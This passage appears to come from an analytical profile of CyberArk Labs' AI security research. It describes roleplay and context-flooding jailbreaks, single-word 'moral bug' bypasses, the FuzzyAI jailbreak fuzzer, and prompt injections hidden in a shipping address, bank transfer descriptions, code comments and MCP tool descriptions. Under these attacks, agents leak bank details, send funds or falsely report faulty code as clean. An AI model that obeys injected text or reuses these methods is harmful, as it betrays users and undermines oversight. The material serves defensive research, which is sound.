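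The precedents show that attackers target automated accounts, but none of them involved an AI agent. The chatbots his team examined in 2024 had little access. The team attacked one at a labour ministry and obtained its code and some internal information, a result he called "pretty limited".

### Jailbreaks, the "moral bug" and FuzzyAI

The attack on the ministry's chatbot was a jailbreak, an input that makes a model do what its training or instructions forbid. Eran Shimony and his colleague Shai Dvash described it in "Operation Grandma", named after a trick in which the user asks the model to play a grandmother. A model that refuses a direct request may comply when the request is part of a story. Lazarovitz said simple attacks like this often work on new technologies.

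The Labs also studied context attacks, which exploit the limit on how much text a model can process at once. When an attacker supplies a large amount of text, sometimes in an unusual encoding, the model may stop following its restrictions.

"Moral bug" is the team's own term. A language model passes text through many layers of artificial neurons, and Lazarovitz said that some points in these layers influence whether the model refuses far more than others do. Wording that affects one of these points can turn a refusal into an answer. His team was trying to trace how models attach moral values to words, and found that replacing a single word with a friendlier one sometimes decided whether an attack worked. Programmers can't fix a moral bug by correcting a line of code, as they usually can in ordinary software, because the bug lies in what the model learned in training.

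Anyone can test whether one word changes a model's answer, but showing which neurons caused the change is much harder, and Lazarovitz himself called models black boxes. He gave no success rates and didn't name any models that had the bug.

During this research the team built FuzzyAI, a testing tool based on fuzzing, in which software tries large numbers of inputs to find ones that cause a failure. The user gives FuzzyAI a request that the model has refused, and the tool rewrites it using different jailbreak methods until one works. The Labs used it to test CORA AI, the AI functions in CyberArk's products. FuzzyAI can reveal a weakness, but a model that passes may still fail against a method the tool doesn't include. Palo Alto Networks now offers it as Idira FuzzyAI.

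Lazarovitz concluded that companies should not use language models to enforce security. An ordinary program applies a fixed rule the same way each time, but a model may refuse a request once and allow it the next time. He recommended setting the limits outside the model, in the systems that grant access.

### AI agents as insiders

In early 2025, OpenAI introduced Operator, an agent that uses websites as a person would. Lazarovitz and Franco (2025), in *Web-Based AI Agents*, called such agents an emerging insider threat. These agents can log in with an employee's credentials and click through business applications without a special connection to them. Lazarovitz and Franco imagined an IT department asking Operator to compare six months of access logs with personnel records and report suspicious accounts. To do so, the agent would need some of the company's most sensitive data.

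Maor Franco was a director of product marketing at CyberArk. The article mostly poses questions for customers, including who is liable for what an agent does with someone's credentials, how a company can monitor the agent and how long the agent keeps data. The authors did not report testing Operator or cite a case of such an agent causing harm.

### The risk "equation"

On CyberArk's podcast in November 2025, Lazarovitz divided an agent into three parts: orchestration, tools and the language model. The orchestration part contains the task, usually written in plain English, and the agent's memory. The tools connect the agent to databases, other services and other agents, and so determine what it can do.

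He then described risk as an "equation" with two factors, the number of agents and the scope of their access, but did not quantify either. More agents give attackers more opportunities, and wider access lets them do more damage with each one. If the dental practice had one agent that could only read the calendar, an attacker would gain little by manipulating it. Ten agents with access to patient records and payroll would be a serious risk.

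The equation leaves out how easily an attacker can get text in front of the agent. An agent that reads only a company's price list is safer than one with the same permissions that reads emails from strangers. Lazarovitz and Cherp (2026) addressed this omission in *How autonomous AI agents like OpenClaw are reshaping enterprise identity security* by adapting the researcher Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta". In their version, an agent is dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the authority to act for a user.

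### The instruction in the shipping address

Lazarovitz's main example is the Labs' attack on an AI agent at a financial company. He did not name the company because the Labs were still disclosing the flaw to it. Vendors used the agent to list their recent orders or create invoices.

The attacker placed a small order and wrote an instruction for the AI agent in the shipping address, which the database stored like any other address. When the vendor later asked for a list of recent orders, the agent read the instruction and followed it. It used its invoice tool to send the attacker an invoice containing the vendor's balance and bank details.

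This is a prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it and the text makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. It works because a model receives both its task and its data as text and can mistake one for the other. Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* explains that without an agent, the same text would stay in the database and do nothing.

Lazarovitz gave two reasons for the attack's success. The first was that nothing filtered the address field. A filter that recognised the instruction would have blocked it before the agent read it. But an attacker can word an instruction in many ways, so a filter will probably miss some.

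The second reason was that the agent had access to the invoice tool. Without it, the agent would still have read the instruction and might have given the vendor a false list of orders but it could not have sent the bank details in an invoice.

Lazarovitz said the agent needed only to list orders, but he had just said that vendors could also use it to create invoices. If so, removing the tool permanently would have broken that feature, and the company would have had to make the tool available only when a vendor wanted an invoice. Letting the model decide when to do this would be unsafe, because the hidden instruction could make the model request the tool. Requiring the vendor to press a button would be safer.

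CyberArk's accounts of the attack also differ. In December 2025 Lazarovitz wrote that a financial services company had deployed the agent. But in *Agentic AI security*, CyberArk's report on an online event where Lazarovitz spoke, Harvey (2025) wrote that the attack happened in "CyberArk Labs testing". The Labs may have rebuilt the company's agent in their own environment. Neither account names the company or the model, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

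### His remedies

Lazarovitz's first step is discovery, which means finding out what agents a company has and what they can reach. In a Palo Alto Networks survey reported in Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1*, most companies could explain what their agents were for, but far fewer could define what the agents could access.

He then recommends zero standing privileges, which make a stolen key useless once the agent's task is over. They would not have stopped the invoice attack if the agent's permissions covered the invoice tool, because the agent misused them during a legitimate task.

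For such cases he recommends monitoring the prompts an agent receives, its answers and its actions, and ending the session if something looks wrong. This depends on fast detection, since an agent can send an invoice in seconds.

He also advises using separate agents for separate tasks, a lesson he said the Labs learned from attacking their own systems. If one agent reads security logs and another responds to threats, an attacker who takes over the log reader can't use it to shut anything down. But the agents still have to communicate, and *Agents Under Attack* (Reiner, 2025), a study by a member of the Labs, showed that an attacker can make one agent pass a jailbreak to the next. How well the separation protects a system therefore depends on how well the messages between agents are checked.

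CyberArk built its product for agents around the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting agents to tools and data. Without such a standard, a developer might build each connection and its credentials into the agent. MCP keeps the connection outside the agent, which Lazarovitz said lets security staff see what the agent requests and supply credentials only for as long as the agent needs them.

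MCP has its own weaknesses. Harvey attributes the invoice attack to a "poisoned" MCP connection and quotes Lazarovitz's warning that easier connections also create "a world of opportunities" for attackers. Thompson (2026), in *Inside CyberArk Labs*, described how attackers can hide instructions in a tool's description or output. Trend Micro found that an MCP program for databases, downloaded more than 100,000 times, still contained a flaw that let attackers get around its read-only limit, even though the flaw had been public for more than a year.

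Lazarovitz's advice closely matches the product his team helped develop. CyberArk (2025) announced the product, Secure AI Agents, in April 2025 and planned a general release for that December. He said it discovers agents, secures their access, monitors them and manages them from creation to removal. According to CyberArk's product page, *Secure AI Agents*, customers can also suspend an agent that behaves abnormally.

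In February 2026, Lazarovitz and Mark Cherp, the Labs' director of security research, wrote an article on OpenClaw, a popular agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, files and messaging apps. They recommended running it in a sealed-off container, limiting the internet addresses it can contact and requiring a person to approve payments and changes to system files. A company can do much of this without CyberArk's products. The article, published five days before CyberArk's sale to Palo Alto Networks closed, is the latest known record of Lazarovitz as vice president of cyber research.

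### Does every attack come back to identity?

In the November 2025 podcast, Lazarovitz said an agent's identity "appears in every attack vector". He based this on his team's research and on the ten main threats to AI agents listed by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. The threats he mentioned included hijacking an agent's behaviour, poisoning its memory, tampering with the model's code and misusing its tools. He said the damage in each case depends on what the agent can access.

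That is true almost by definition, since an agent with no access can't do much harm, but it doesn't show that identity controls are the best defence against every attack. Reiner studied a system of four agents that review and correct a company's code, and described six kinds of attack through the language model. Reiner recommends least privilege against only one of them, in which the attacker uses the agents' wide access to change a project that is otherwise out of reach. Reiner recommends filters and testing against known attacks for all six, and for some of them checks on the model's output or fixed rules in place of its decisions. In another of the attacks, a hidden comment makes the reviewing agent report that faulty code has no problems. The agent needs no excess permissions for this, because its job is to report on code.

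Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, found that the Dutch bank Bunq's AI assistant was vulnerable to an attack similar to the invoice attack. An attacker could send a customer one cent and put an instruction in the transfer's description. When the customer asked the assistant about the account, it read the description and could display a phishing message. Blue41, the security company that did the test, pointed out that the message would appear in the bank's own app and could mention real transactions. In this case, though, the assistant had to read transactions and answer customers, so taking away either permission would have made it useless.

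Malicious add-ons are also hard to stop with permissions alone. Lazarovitz and Cherp cited a Koi Security audit that found 341 of 2,857 OpenClaw add-ons were malicious. Narrow permissions would limit what these add-ons could steal, but someone still has to check add-ons before users install them.

Lazarovitz conceded part of this himself, saying that an agent in a person's browser or programming tool has the same access as that person, so protecting passwords and keys "will not help". He compared the danger to a rogue administrator and recommended the controls that companies use for administrators, which monitor and restrict what happens after login. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, notes that identity systems check logins and were not designed to detect the misuse of legitimate activity by an agent. Okta, another company that sells identity products,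 has little reason to play down identity, but it also considers identity and broad access rules insufficient and wants an agent's permissions to change with each task.

Other research puts more weight on how companies build their agents. Unit 42, the threat research group at Palo Alto Networks, attacked two versions of the same application and traced most weaknesses to insecure design, wrong settings and unsafe tools. It also found that attackers don't always need a prompt injection. *AI agent identity security demands layered defenses, Omdia says* (Faye, 2026) reports that the research firm Omdia asked 400 security leaders what should protect their AI agents, and they chose data security platforms most often, ahead of identity platforms.

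### The ratios of machines to people

Lazarovitz supported his warnings by citing the number of machine identities. In March 2025 he said there were 45 for each human identity, and in November he said there were more than 80. CyberArk had published the figure of 45 in April 2022, almost three years before he cited it (CyberArk, 2022). CyberArk's *Identity Security* gives the sample size as 1,750.

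The higher figure comes from a 2025 survey. According to CyberArk's *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1*, the market research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 2,600 security decision makers at organisations with at least 500 employees, and the exact ratio was 82 to 1. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) gives a ratio of 109 to 1, based on 2,930 respondents, and counts AI agents as machines.

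These figures come from survey answers rather than counts of accounts. According to CyberArk's 2025 announcement, machine identities are mostly unknown to the organisations that have them, which makes the respondents' answers doubtful. Machine identities probably outnumber people by a wide margin in large companies, but the surveys are weak evidence for the exact ratio or its growth.

The ratio also doesn't show how much access the machines have. In his August 2024 article, Lazarovitz cited a survey in which 68% of security professionals said that up to half of their machine identities could reach sensitive data, which could mean anything from hardly any to half.

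### The forecast of a major breach by 2027

In March 2025 Lazarovitz told listeners to expect a machine identity to play some part in the next major breach. This was a safe prediction because nearly every large break-in involves a key or service account at some stage. In November he went further, saying organisations should prepare for the likelihood of a major breach by 2027 in which an AI agent would be "the key factor".

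He did not define "major" or "key factor", and "by 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. From the context, he meant agents that companies use themselves, so the October 2026 attack on the European Commission, in which the intruders reportedly used an AI hacking program, doesn't clearly count.

A theft described by the software company FinBox comes closer to what Lazarovitz forecast. An attacker hid a command in an ordinary-looking prompt to xAI's model Grok. Grok followed it, and a connected bot sent $204,000 in digital tokens to an outside wallet. The attacker stole no keys and exploited no flaw in the payment code. FinBox blamed the theft on the fact that nothing checked whether the command was legitimate, which supports Lazarovitz's call for limits outside the model. But the loss was small for a "major breach", and the attacker did not break into an organisation's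 network. As of early December 2026, his forecast has neither clearly come true nor clearly failed.

Gartner, a research firm, made a bolder, more testable forecast that by 2028 companies would trace 25% of their breaches to the abuse of AI agents. CyberArk quoted the forecast when it announced Secure AI Agents.

### Catastrophe, alignment and regulation

In October 2024 the podcast's host, David Puner, asked whether films about murderous machines seemed less far-fetched now. Lazarovitz said the world seemed to be moving towards such a scenario, but "the distance here is still great". He mentioned that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever took the possibility seriously.

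He reasoned that AI still mostly helped people make decisions. He also said that the machines in films are malicious from the start, whereas real systems do harm when attackers misuse them. He thought that limited access and better training would reduce the danger. Lazarovitz almost certainly also said that he expected AI eventually to make decisions that affect the physical world, such as changing the temperature in a data centre. CyberArk's transcript credits that passage to Puner, but the speaker repeats Lazarovitz's earlier point with the words "as I mentioned", and Puner then responds to it.

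His first reason was weaker by February 2026, when he and Cherp described agents that run commands and manage email on their own and called AI assistants only "allegedly obedient". He did not return to the question of catastrophe in his 2025 podcast interviews.

Lazarovitz treats alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend, as one of several layers of security. In March 2025 he said it was surprising and perhaps "a little disturbing" how easily people could get around it. He has focused on attackers who manipulate models and has said little about models that might pursue their own aims, though he wants companies to detect "rogue" agents. Limits outside the model could help in both cases, because they don't depend on why an agent misbehaves.

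He has said even less about regulation. When Puner asked in November 2025 how regulators were approaching AI agents, Lazarovitz named OWASP and the US standards agency NIST, neither of which regulates AI companies. He said NIST distinguishes between agents that work one after another and agents controlled by a central one. He expected the central agent to be more exposed to tool misuse because it has so many tools. He did not say whether governments should require any of the protections he recommends.
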